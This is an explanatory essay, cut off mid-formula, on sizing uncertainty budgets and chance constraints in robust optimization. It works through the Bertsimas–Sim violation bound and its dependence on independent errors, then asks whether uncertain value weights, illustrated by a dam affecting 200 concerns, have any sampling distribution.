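# Sizing uncertainty budgets when value functions have no sampling distribution

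## What do uncertainty budgets and chance constraints promise?

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that stay acceptable when some of the numbers behind them are wrong. An ordinary optimization problem has a goal, such as low cost, and constraints, such as a limit on pollution. The solver treats every number in the problem as exact, but many are forecasts or measurements, and an error in them can cause the chosen plan to violate its constraints. A robust method accepts a slightly worse result on the goal in exchange for a margin for error. Practitioners often use probability to set that margin, making it large enough that a constraint will fail only rarely.

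That answer assumes that the uncertain numbers vary at random. But sometimes they describe what matters, as in a value function, which ranks or scores outcomes. A person, a public body or an AI system serving either may have to act without knowing how heavily to weigh one harm against another, and those weights are not drawn at random. The method developed through work on engineering problems, where its assumptions are easiest to see.

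### A small error in the data

The simplest kind of constraint is linear. A decision consists of n quantities x₁, …, xₙ. Each has a coefficient, and the weighted total must not exceed a limit b:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) begins with PILOT4, a problem from NETLIB, a public collection of linear problems used to test solvers. PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted total to reach at least 23.387, and its coefficients include figures like 15.79081 and 84.644257. Such numbers usually describe a technology or a forecast, and hardly anyone knows them to more than three or four digits. If these untidy coefficients are accurate only to within 0.1%, then in the worst case the solver's optimal solution misses the target by more than 104.9, about 450% of the target.

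At the optimal solution, one exact term contributes about 104,958 and seven uncertain terms subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly the required minimum of 23.39. A 0.1% error in the 104,935 is about 105, more than four times that difference.

It may be unfair to assume that all seven errors point the wrong way, so Ben-Tal and his co-authors also drew the errors independently and uniformly from the range of plus or minus 0.1%, a thousand times. The constraint failed in half of the draws, as expected when errors are symmetric and the solution has no slack. The shortfall averaged 125% of the target and exceeded 150% in 18% of the draws. PILOT4 is the extreme case, but in 13 of about 90 NETLIB problems, errors of just 0.01% were enough to violate a constraint by more than 50%. Guarding against 0.1% errors with robust solutions worsened the objective by less than 1% in every NETLIB problem.

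### Sets, budgets and chance constraints

To build such a solution, the modeller first says how wrong each coefficient could be. Coefficient aⱼ gets a nominal value āⱼ, which is the central estimate, and a half-width hⱼ, the furthest that the true value may lie from the estimate. The scaled error ηⱼ is the deviation divided by the half-width, so that

aⱼ = āⱼ + hⱼηⱼ, with ηⱼ between −1 and 1.

The uncertainty set is the collection of coefficient values for which a decision must satisfy the constraint. A decision that satisfies it for every value in the set is robust feasible. In the framework of Ben-Tal and colleagues, the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the true data lie inside the set.

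Soyster, who in 1973 published the first model of this kind, protected against everything. Every coefficient may sit at its worst value at the same time, and the constraint becomes

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + h₁|x₁| + … + hₙ|xₙ| ≤ b.

Full protection can be expensive, as Ben-Tal and colleagues show with an investor who divides a dollar among 200 assets. One is cash, which pays a certain 5%. The other 199 pay more on average, but each could do worse than cash in a bad year. An investor who protects against all 199 having a bad year at once keeps the whole dollar in cash and gives up the higher average return.

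A budget of uncertainty, written Γ, relaxes this. It is the number of uncertain coefficients that may sit at their worst values at once, and if Γ has a fractional part, one more coefficient may move partway. Formally, the uncertainty set now contains only those scaled errors whose sizes |η₁| + … + |ηₙ| add up to at most Γ, with each size still capped at 1. The worst member of the set spends the whole budget where it hurts most, on the coefficients with the largest hⱼ|xⱼ|. For a whole-number Γ the constraint becomes

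ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + (the sum of the Γ largest hⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

The robust problem reduces to the nominal problem when Γ is 0 and to Soyster's when Γ is n. It stays linear, so ordinary software can solve it. With a budget of about 46 out of 199, the investor moves the money out of the bank and expects a profit of at least 10%, with at most a 0.5% chance of falling short if the returns are independent.

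That last clause belongs to a different tradition. A chance constraint is a requirement that a constraint hold with probability at least 1 − ε:

P(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε

Here the violation probability is the probability that the chosen decision breaks the constraint, and the tolerance ε is the largest violation probability that the decision-maker accepts. Chance constraints date from the work of Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) gives 0.05 or less as a typical tolerance for cautious decision-makers. Its examples include an electricity company that limits the probability of failing to meet peak demand and a retailer that limits the probability of running out of stock.

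Chance constraints are natural to state but hard to compute with. Even when the errors are independent and uniform, computing the exact violation probability is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for large problems. With an uncertainty budget Γ, the modeller can instead solve an easy robust problem, choosing Γ large enough that the violation probability is provably below ε.

*Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) describes the uncertain coefficients of a robust problem as a "deterministic yet unknown vector" in a set, which involves no randomness. According to the paper, robust optimizers later had to connect this description with probability to establish their method as a competitor to stochastic optimization, the older approach that treats the data as random from the start. Modellers could also use the connection to decide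 how large to make the set before they had a solution to examine.

### A plan that touches 200 concerns

Now suppose the uncertain coefficients are values. A planned dam affects 200 concerns, such as displaced households, a drowned wetland and construction noise. The planners can measure how much the dam affects each concern, but they are much less sure how much each effect matters. For every concern they have a nominal weight and a half-width. Total disvalue, the sum of weight times effect over the 200 concerns, must stay below a limit.

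Two simplifications make the example easy to work with. Every scaled error counts equally: if one weight moves from its nominal value to its worst value, total disvalue rises by exactly one unit, whichever concern it is. And at the nominal weights the plan sits exactly Γ units below the limit. The constraint therefore fails when, and only when,

η₁ + η₂ + … + η₂₀₀ > Γ.

With a budget of Γ = 46, the plan just meets the limit when any 46 of the 200 weights are at their worst and the other 154 are at their nominal values. In general, a budget guarantees that the plan is safe if at most Γ weights are at their worst and the rest are nominal, or more broadly, if the sizes of the errors add up to no more than Γ. This guarantee is deterministic, so it doesn't require estimating how likely the errors are.

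The condition can fail even when no weight is near its worst. If all 200 weights are too low by a quarter of their half-width, the true errors sum to 50 and the plan breaks the limit. The description "safe unless 47 weights are at their worst" is therefore false.

Under the probabilistic promise, the plan is probably safe even in cases like these, where the errors exceed the budget and fall outside the set the plan was designed for. If the 200 errors are independent and average out to zero, the positive and negative ones will mostly cancel. Far more than 46 weights may be off, but the chance that the errors sum to more than 46 is at most about 0.5% by the standard bound.

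A plan can be very unlikely to fail even when the deterministic promise never applies. Suppose an independent flip of a fair coin decides each of the 200 weights, putting it at one end of its range with an error of +1 or −1. The sizes of the errors then always add up to 200, so no possible outcome lies within the budget of 46. Yet the plan fails only if at least 124 of the 200 coins fall on the harmful side, which is very rare. Ben-Tal and colleagues make the same observation about a close relative of the budget set, and they conclude that its protection cannot come from containing nearly all of the random outcomes. In the coin example, the plan is protected because positive and negative errors tend to cancel when the coins are fair and independent.

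### Unknown values and indeterminate values

A list of 200 weights is a value function, or at least the part of one that is relevant to the dam. Here, a value function is admissible if the available evidence, preferences or judgements do not rule it out. In the example, a list is admissible if each weight lies within its half-width of the nominal value. The planners' uncertainty is that many lists are admissible and only some of them put the dam over the limit.

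Values are unknown if one admissible value function is correct but nobody has identified it, and indeterminate if no single one is correct, so that several would remain admissible even after further inquiry.

The philosophy of probability has a similar distinction. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi complained that Bayesians, who represent belief by exact probabilities, often confuse the claim that people measure their own degrees of belief imprecisely with the claim that a degree of belief sometimes ought to have no exact value, however well one measures it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes a later passage in which Levi allows that a person may see "very clear and cool" that a numerically exact judgement would be arbitrary. Similarly, a planner may be unable to give the wetland an exact weight because the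 right weight is hard to find, or because no exact weight exists.

Neither condition is the same as indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports the philosopher Mark Kaplan's distinction between indifference and indecision. Someone who is indifferent between two options has judged them equally good, while someone who is undecided has made no such judgement. A small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may not end indecision. For example, a planner who cannot rank the dam against a gas plant may still be unable to rank them after the dam's designers save one more field.

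The constraint depends on whether values are unknown or indeterminate. If they are unknown, the errors η₁, …, η₂₀₀ have true amounts, and the dam either breaks the limit or keeps it. In PILOT4, for example, the coefficients are fixed, but engineers do not know them exactly. If values are indeterminate, and the dam breaks the limit under some admissible value functions but not others, there may be no fact about whether it breaks the limit. It is then unclear what event a violation probability would refer to.

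### Three readings of the probability

Even where the event is clear, "a violation probability of 0.5%" can mean several things.

The probability in a chance constraint can be a long-run frequency. In the simplest version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the probability of an attribute in a class of cases is the proportion of those cases that have it. Other versions use the proportion that would emerge if the series went on for ever. A call centre can read its chance constraints this way, since thousands of people ring every day and some fraction of them wait too long. For the dam, this reading requires a series of cases in which the weights vary and about one case in 200 breaks the limit.

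The probability can be a credence, which is a person's degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who championed this reading, tied credence to betting. A person's credence in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A planner whose credence in a violation is 0.5% would price a one-dollar ticket at half a cent. Because the probability describes the planner's belief, it can apply to a dam that is the only one of its kind.

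A state of belief can also be represented by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, the probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest and highest values the set allows, here 0 and 2/3, are the lower and upper probability of blue. A cautious planner would require the upper probability of a violation to stay below ε. Optimization researchers call a requirement of this form an ambiguous chance constraint, which must hold under every distribution in a given family.

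Robust optimizers have long said that their method does not depend on random data. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, suggest that it may be the only reasonable approach when the uncertainty is not stochastic. That fits the deterministic promise, which holds for weights of any origin. But that promise is conditional and gives the planners no reason to think that 46 is enough, or that 20 would be too few. The investor chose 46 based on the probability of falling short, and that calculation assumed that the returns were independent and random. The planners' weights are not drawn from any distribution, so the calculation does not justify 46 for them.

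## How is the violation bound derived, and how much of it rests on independence?

Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, derived the bound that gives the 0.5% in the dam example. If n coefficients are uncertain and the budget is Γ, a robust feasible decision breaks its constraint with probability at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

With Γ = 46 and n = 200, the exponent is −2,116/400 = −5.29, and the bound is 0.5%. The derivation assumes that each scaled error lies between −1 and 1 and has a distribution symmetric about zero, so an error of +0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3. It also assumes that the errors are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. The distributions can otherwise have any shape and can differ between coefficients, and the modeller doesn't need to know them.

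### From a broken constraint to a sum of errors

The first part of the argument is ordinary algebra. Write dⱼ for hⱼ|xⱼ|, the most that coefficient j can add to the total. Where xⱼ is negative, reverse the sign of ηⱼ, so that a positive error is always a harmful one. (A symmetric error has the same distribution after the reversal.) Suppose for simplicity that Γ is a whole number. A robust feasible decision then keeps a margin at least as large as the sum of the Γ largest dⱼ, so the constraint can fail only if

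d₁η₁ + … + dₙηₙ > the sum of the Γ largest dⱼ.

Call the coefficients with the Γ largest dⱼ the protected ones, and let d* be the smallest dⱼ among them. Now move the protected coefficients' errors to the right-hand side, where each protected coefficient contributes dⱼ(1 − ηⱼ). That amount is never negative, because no error exceeds 1. Replacing dⱼ with the smaller d* therefore cannot raise the right-hand side, and the inequality still holds. Dividing by d* and moving the errors back gives

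γ₁η₁ + … + γₙηₙ > Γ,

where γⱼ is 1 for a protected coefficient and dⱼ/d*, which is at most 1, for any other. In the dam example every γⱼ is 1, and the condition is simply that the 200 errors sum to more than Γ.

### The probability argument, line by line

Write S for the weighted sum on the left. Markov's inequality says that a quantity which is never negative, and whose average is m, reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. S itself can be negative, so Bertsimas and Sim apply the inequality to e raised to the power θS, where θ is any positive number:

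P(S ≥ Γ) ≤ E[exp(θS)] / exp(θΓ).

E is the average over the joint distribution of the errors. This line requires only that the joint distribution exists.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. When the errors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

E[exp(θS)] = E[exp(θγ₁η₁)] × … × E[exp(θγₙηₙ)].

Independence enters the derivation in this line and nowhere else.

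Each factor on the right is the average of a power series in ηⱼ:

1 + θγⱼE[ηⱼ] + (θγⱼ)²E[ηⱼ²]/2! + (θγⱼ)³E[ηⱼ³]/3! + …

Symmetry makes the average of every odd power zero, which removes every second term. The limits on the errors do the rest: since no error is larger than 1 in size, the average of an even power is at most 1. So each factor is at most

1 + (θγⱼ)²/2! + (θγⱼ)⁴/4! + … ≤ exp(θ²γⱼ²/2),

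where the inequality follows from comparing the two series term by term. Because γⱼ is at most 1, each factor is at most exp(θ²/2), and the product of all n factors is at most exp(nθ²/2). Putting this back into the first line gives

P(S ≥ Γ) ≤ exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ).

This holds for every positive θ, so the modeller can pick the θ that minimizes the right-hand side. The exponent is quadratic in θ and reaches its minimum, −Γ²/2n, at θ = Γ/n, which gives the bound.

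Solving for the budget gives Γ = √(2n ln(1/ε)), or 42.9 for the dam at a tolerance of 1%. The budget grows with the square root of n, so it covers a smaller share of the coefficients as n increases.

Symmetry matters less than the derivation suggests. In their 2021 paper on probabilistic guarantees, Bertsimas and colleagues obtain the same bound for independent errors between −1 and 1 that average zero, whether or not they are symmetric. The errors do have to average zero, however. If the nominal weights are too low by a quarter of a half-width on average, the expected sum of the errors is 50. The same argument then applies to deviations from that sum, so the planners would need a budget of 50 + 42.9 = 92.9. Even an average error of 0.05 adds 10 to the budget.

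The bound can also be much too cautious, because replacing every γⱼ with 1 discards information about the decision. Suppose that 100 of the concerns can each add one unit to total disvalue, the other 100 can each add a tenth of a unit, and the plan sits 46 units below the limit. A second bound from Bertsimas and colleagues uses the finished decision. It divides the square of the margin by twice the sum of the squared dⱼ, which here gives exp(−2,116/202), or about 0.003%. The modeller can compute this figure only after solving the problem, so it can be used to check a plan but not to choose Γ in advance.

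### The best possible bound and what protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim also found the best bound that their assumptions allow. The worst case turns out to be n fair coins, each giving an error of +1 or −1. When n + Γ is even, the bound is the probability that at least (n + Γ)/2 of the coins land on the harmful side, which amounts to counting sign patterns. For other values of Γ it interpolates between neighbouring counts. With ν = (n + Γ)/2, and μ for the fractional part of ν, the formula is

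B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ × [(1 − μ) × C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + the sum of C(n, l) for l from ⌊ν⌋ + 1 to n],

where C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l coins out of n and ⌊ν⌋ is ν rounded down. For the dam with Γ = 46, this is the probability of at least 123 harmful coins out of 200, about 0.07%. The exponential bound is seven times as large.

The proof adds the errors one at a time and shows that the worst case for each new error is an extreme value, +1 or −1. It also uses independence, since the distribution of the earlier errors must not depend on the new one's value.

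Bertsimas and Sim tabulate the budgets that keep the violation probability below 1%:

| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ from the exponential bound | Γ from the binomial bound | Binomial Γ as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With five coefficients, only full protection meets the tolerance. If each coefficient independently has an even chance of falling on its harmful side, all five do so with probability 1/32, or about 3%, which is above the tolerance.

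Bertsimas and Sim measured how much protection lowers the best achievable value in a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. There were 200 items with nominal weights between 20 and 29, each uncertain by 10%, and the limit was 4,000. The best load was worth 5,592 with no protection and 5,283, or 5.5% less, with full protection. A budget of 36.8 reduced the value by only 1.54%, with a bound of 0.57% on the probability of exceeding the limit. A budget of 82 reduced it by 3.29%, with a bound of about five in a billion.

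Accepting some risk of violation gains less when each constraint has few uncertain coefficients. Bertsimas and Sim also solved PILOT4, the NETLIB problem with the untidy coefficients, allowing errors of up to 2%. Its constraints have at most 29 uncertain coefficients each. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%, and accepting a violation probability of 2.3% reduced that loss only to 6.90%.

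They tested the bound on a portfolio of 150 stocks, simulating 10,000 sets of returns. The portfolio fell short of its guaranteed value in 6.0% of the simulations with a budget of 20 and in 0.9% with a budget of 30, both close to the theoretical bound. But each simulated return was drawn independently, with equal chances of its best and worst values. The experiment therefore confirms that the bound is tight when its assumptions hold, but does not test whether real returns satisfy them.

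### When the errors move together

A single shared source of error can break independence. If the loader weighed all 200 items on one scale and the scale reads too low, every item is heavier than its nominal weight, and the figure of five in a billion no longer applies. Similarly, if the planners' weights came from a survey that missed the people living downstream, the weights on many different harms may all be too low.

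The budget that the dam needs for a tolerance of 1% depends heavily on how far the errors move together:

| Assumption about the 200 errors | Budget for a 1% tolerance | Violation probability with Γ = 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and symmetric | 33.9 | at most 0.07% |
| Independent, averaging zero | 42.9 | at most 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between every pair, sum roughly normal | 109 | about 16% |
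| Uncorrelated, averaging zero, variance at most 1 | 141 | at most 8.6% |
| One random sign shared by all | 200 | 50% |

Two errors are uncorrelated if there is no linear relation between them, which is a much weaker condition than independence. If the errors are uncorrelated but possibly dependent, their variances still add, so the variance of the sum is at most 200. Cantelli's inequality says that a quantity with mean zero and variance v reaches a level t with probability at most v/(v + t²). Setting 200/(200 + Γ²) equal to 0.01 gives Γ² = 19,800, or Γ = 140.7. Bertsimas and colleagues use the closely related Chebyshev inequality, which gives 141.4.

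It might seem that a budget this large only reflects a crude inequality. But it is possible to construct uncorrelated errors that need almost all of it. Let every error be +1 or −1, and choose at random how many are harmful:

- with probability 1.035%, 169 of the 200;
- with probability 71.4%, 99 of them;
- otherwise, exactly 100.

Then pick at random which weights these are. The sum is 138, −2 or 0 in the three cases, with mean zero and variance 200. Each weight alone is a fair coin and any two have zero correlation, so examining the weights singly or in pairs would not distinguish them from 200 independent coins. Yet the plan fails with probability 1.035% for every budget below 138.

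Now suppose that the errors have a variance of 1 and that every pair has a correlation of 0.05. This is a weak relation, since a linear prediction of one error from another would remove only a quarter of 1% of its variance. But there are 200 × 199 ordered pairs, and each adds 0.05 to the variance of the sum:

200 + 200 × 199 × 0.05 = 2,190.

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 46.8, compared with 14.1 for independent errors. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations about 1% of the time, so if the sum is roughly normal, the budget must be about 109. The original budget of 46 is now less than one standard deviation, so the plan fails about 16% of the time.

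Adding coefficients helps little when their errors are correlated, because only the independent part of the errors cancels more completely as the number of coefficients grows. With 2,000 weights and the same correlation, the budget is about 1,045, still more than half of the weights, compared with 105 if the errors were independent.

The figure of 109 also depends on the normal approximation, because the correlation alone does not determine the budget. Suppose that all the coins have the same probability of landing on the harmful side, and that this probability is equally likely to be 39% or 61%. The correlation is then 0.05, and a budget of about 73 is enough. But other coins with the same correlation could all land on the harmful side together 2% of the time, and the budget would then have to be at least 200.

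In the extreme case of dependence, one coin flip decides the sign of all 200 errors, each of size 1. Their sum is either +200 or −200, so the plan fails with probability 1/2 for every budget below 200. Each error is still symmetric and within its limits, but the factorization step in the derivation no longer holds, because the average of exp(θS) is (exp(200θ) + exp(−200θ))/2, which is far larger than the product of the 200 separate averages.

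Bertsimas and colleagues prove a bound that holds however the errors depend on one another, as long as each error is between −1 and 1 and averages zero. For the budget set, the bound is exp(−Γ²/2n²), which has n² where the original has n. With 200 weights, a tolerance of 1% would require Γ = 200 × √(2 ln 100), or about 607, but full protection is only Γ = 200. Even at full protection, where failure is impossible, the bound is still 61%. If the planners know nothing about how their errors depend on one another, this bound does not justify choosing any budget below full protection.

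### Counting independent sources

Bertsimas and Sim were aware of the problem and proposed a model for correlated data. A few independent sources of uncertainty drive all the coefficients. If there are K sources, with scaled values η̃₁, …, η̃_K between −1 and 1, then coefficient j is

aⱼ = āⱼ + g₁ⱼη̃₁ + … + g_Kⱼη̃_K,

where gₖⱼ measures how strongly source k moves coefficient j. Their example is a portfolio whose expected returns come from a regression, so that the same few factors affect every asset.

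The budget Γ now limits how many sources, rather than coefficients, can take their worst values at once. The protection for source k is its combined effect on the decision, |gₖ₁x₁ + … + gₖₙxₙ|, and the robust constraint adds up the Γ largest of these effects. The problem stays linear. The violation probability is at most B(K, Γ), the binomial bound with the number of sources, K, in place of the number of coefficients.

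In the dam example, suppose the 200 weights fall into ten groups of 20, and the weights within each group move together. Each group then acts as one source of error that can add 20 units to total disvalue. According to the table for ten coefficients, the planners need a budget of 8.2 sources, or a margin of 164 units. With 100 pairs of weights, they need a budget of 24.3 sources, or 48.6 units. With five groups of 40, they need full protection. Adding concerns to the list therefore lowers the share that needs protection only if the new concerns bring independent errors.

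This is an improvement for anyone who knows the sources, but the modeller has to supply every gₖⱼ, and the proof still assumes that the sources are independent. Past returns can give an investor evidence about both the gₖⱼ and the independence assumption. The planners would instead have to identify the moral or empirical disagreements that underlie their 200 weights, and then argue that an error about one disagreement is independent of errors about the others.

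### Violating the constraint and leaving the set

Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the probability that the true weights fall outside the uncertainty set is only an upper limit on the violation probability. A violation probability of 0.5% therefore does not imply 99.5% confidence that the weights lie in the set. In the earlier coin example, the errors always fell outside the set, and the plan still rarely failed.

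The gap is almost as wide for independent errors that are uniform between −1 and 1. The size of each error averages 0.5, so the 200 sizes add up to about 100, with a standard deviation of about 4.1. A budget of 46 is 13 standard deviations below this, so the errors will almost never lie in the set. To contain them 99% of the time, the budget would need to be about 109.5.

To keep the constraint 99% of the time, the planners need far less. Bertsimas and colleagues show that the exponent in the bound can be three times as large when the errors are symmetric and most likely to be near zero. The result also covers uniform errors. This larger exponent lowers the required budget to 24.8. The difference arises because errors in either direction use up the budget, but the constraint is violated only if they add up in the harmful direction.

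Bertsimas and colleagues also give a geometric account. If the errors are independent, the violation probability is at most exp(−ρ²/2), where ρ is the radius of the largest ball, centred on the nominal values, that fits inside the set. For the budget set, they can ignore the cap on individual errors because the true errors always respect it, so the radius is Γ/√n. With Γ = 46 that is about 3.25, which again gives 0.5%. A list of 200 errors of size 1 lies well outside the ball, at a distance of √200, or about 14.1. The bound still holds because the constraint can fail in only one direction, and independent errors rarely add up to a large total in any direction fixed in advance.

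The guarantee therefore covers one constraint and one decision, which the planners must choose without seeing the errors. If the dam had to satisfy ten such constraints, the planners could keep the sum of the violation probabilities below 1% by allowing 0.1% for each. Under the exponential bound, this would raise each budget from 42.9 to 52.6. A set that contained the true weights 99% of the time would protect all ten constraints at once, but Bertsimas and colleagues warn that such a set can be prohibitively large.

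### Setting the margin from samples

If the modeller has data, there is a way to avoid assumptions about how the coefficients depend on one another. In the scenario approach, the modeller collects N complete examples of the uncertain data, called scenarios, and chooses the best decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, review the theory and give a rule for how many scenarios are enough. Let k be the number of decision variables, ε the tolerance and β the accepted chance that an unlucky sample leads to a decision that exceeds the tolerance. It is enough to choose N so that

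the sum of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1, is at most β.

With one decision variable, only the first term remains, and the rule becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. Suppose the planners only have to decide how many units below the limit the dam should stay. They obtain N complete lists of 200 weights, add up the errors in each list and set the margin to the largest sum. This margin is too small only if all N lists missed the worst 1% of cases, which happens with probability at most 0.99ᴺ. For a tolerance of 1% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, they need 1,375 lists.

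The weights within a list can depend on one another in any way, and the method accounts for the dependence without anyone having to describe it. For example, if one coin flip decides all 200 signs, about half of the 1,375 lists will have errors that sum to 200, and the planners will choose full protection.

However, the method needs independence elsewhere. Geng and Xie list the conditions: a probability distribution exists and does not change, the scenarios are independent draws from it, and the problem is convex (for a linear constraint like the dam's, this mainly rules out yes-or-no decisions). The method also requires many scenarios when there are many decisions. A simpler and looser version of the rule sets N at (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + k). With 200 decision variables and the same tolerance and confidence, that is nearly 43,000 scenarios.

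Samples can also help to choose Γ directly. Geng and Xie describe a test, due to Nemirovski and Shapiro, that works for a decision produced by any method. The modeller solves the robust problem with a trial budget and counts how often the resulting decision fails in fresh scenarios. The count gives an upper limit on the violation probability at a chosen confidence level. If no failures occur in 1,375 scenarios, the limit is 1%, with the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. If the limit is too high, the modeller raises Γ and tries again with new data. Another method, which Bertsimas and colleagues review, uses past observations and a statistical hypothesis test to construct the uncertainty set itself. The set's shape depends on what the modeller assumes about the distribution, so it need not be a budget set.

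Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, bound the risk of a decision from the same scenarios that produced it, so a modeller with little data doesn't have to hold any back for testing. The bound depends on the smallest number of those scenarios that would have produced the same decision. It can also cover a stricter requirement that played no part in the design, by counting the scenarios in which the decision fails to meet it. For a controller designed to keep a machine stable, the stricter requirement might be stability by a set margin.

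*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to decisions that must satisfy several criteria, as when several agents with different requirements must agree on a plan. It bounds the risk of failing each criterion and the risk of failing at least one. Treating the risks together gives much tighter bounds than adding up separate bounds.

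Neither 2026 paper fits Γ. Both bound the risk of the decision directly, which makes a budget unnecessary when there are enough data. Both also model the scenarios as independent draws from a single distribution, which may be unknown but must exist. Garatti and colleagues come closest to a problem about values, since different agents can bring different criteria. But their model fixes those criteria and lets the environment in which the decision will operate vary at random, whereas in the dam example the criteria themselves are uncertain. To set a margin or a budget by any of these methods, the planners would need a sample of complete lists of weights, drawn independently from the same distribution.

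## Do admissible value functions have a sampling distribution?

The planners could collect that sample if some repeatable process produced complete lists of weights. If the values are unknown, the process would have to generate errors around one correct list. Indeterminate values have no correct list, so no such process could exist for them.

### Unknown values and the missing reference class

If values are unknown, the planners can get a frequency only by placing the dam in a class of cases, and many classes fit. They could group it with the agency's other dams, with other plans the agency assessed using the same survey, or with other plans that have a margin of 46 units. The share of violations may differ between these classes, so a figure of 0.5% is incomplete until someone chooses a class.

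Engineers can sensibly attach frequencies to errors in fixed numbers, such as the coefficients of PILOT4, because someone has tested the measuring instruments against known standards and counted how often they miss by a given amount. Attaching frequencies to errors in values would require testing a method of eliciting weights on cases where the correct weights were already known. Nobody has such cases when the correct values are in dispute. Past dams would not provide them either, because if the same weights are correct for every dam, a mistake about the weights carries over from each dam to the next, even though the dams differ in their effects.

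The planners might try to infer the weights from what people do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much could be learned from unlimited evidence of this kind about reward functions, which score each step an agent takes. They grouped together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot tell apart the functions in a group.

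For example, suppose that opening a floodgate floods either a field or a wetland, with equal chance. An operator who minimizes expected harm will behave in the same way whether the two floods cost 5 units each, 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. In general, the field can cost 5 + c and the wetland 5 − c, for any number c. Now a new channel changes the odds, and the gate floods the field 90% of the time. The expected cost becomes

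0.9 × (5 + c) + 0.1 × (5 − c) = 5 + 0.8c,

which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any expected reward in the new one.

Better questions, such as asking people to compare a flooded field directly with a flooded wetland, shrink the group. If people's mistakes follow exactly the pattern that the learner assumes, unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons without mistakes reveal less, because they give only an ordering. They leave at least the scale of the rewards open, and the dam's limit is a number on that scale. The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data are good enough for choosing the best policy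 in an unchanged environment.

None of this gives c a frequency distribution. The planners' half-widths may rule out extreme values of c, but data that fit every remaining value equally well cannot show how often c is large. A Bayesian can assign prior probabilities to the values of c, but the data will never change the relative sizes of those probabilities.

### Indeterminate values and sets of utility functions

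If values are indeterminate, no value function is the true one, so "the probability of violating the true value function" refers to nothing. Economists have a precise account of preferences like this. Standard utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person can compare any two options. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without this assumption. One of the theorems was false as stated, but Aumann (1964) published a correction showing that it holds under stronger conditions, for example when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences.

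Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set U of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms. For any two lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. If some members of U favour p and others favour q, the person has no preference between them.

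The members of U together describe one person's preferences at one time, and different sets of functions can describe the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues show that U is unique in a well-defined sense, but this uniqueness doesn't determine how many members U has. We therefore shouldn't treat U as a population and ask what share of its members the dam violates.

Suppose that U contains two value functions, A and B, that total disvalue is 110 under A and 80 under B, and that the limit is 100. The dam then violates the limit under half of the set. It also violates the limit under a mixture of three parts A and one part B, which gives 102.5. Adding any number of mixtures to U leaves the preferences unchanged, because whatever is at least as good under both A and B is at least as good under any mixture of them. If the planners added nine mixtures with at least three parts A to one part B,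 the dam would violate the limit under 10 members out of 11. If they instead included every mixture and spread probability evenly over the proportions, the probability of a violation would be one third.

Frequencies may still be available for factual questions. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. A planner who cannot rank the dam because the wetland's recovery is hard to predict has one utility function and several probability distributions. If the planner knows how the wetland will fare but cannot settle how much that matters, there is one distribution and several utility functions. Ecological records can provide frequencies for wetland recovery, but not for what a recovered wetland is worth. If that worth is indeterminate in Levi's sense, there is no single value for more careful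 measurement to converge on.

### What repeated judgements and surveys sample

Several random processes produce value judgements, and each can give ε a meaning. The simplest is noise in one person's answers. If the planners ask someone on a hundred mornings how much weight to give the wetland, the answers will vary. A tolerance of 1% would then mean that the person's answers put the dam over the limit on at most 1% of mornings.

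In the usual model of this noise, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse, a person chooses the first of two outcomes with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

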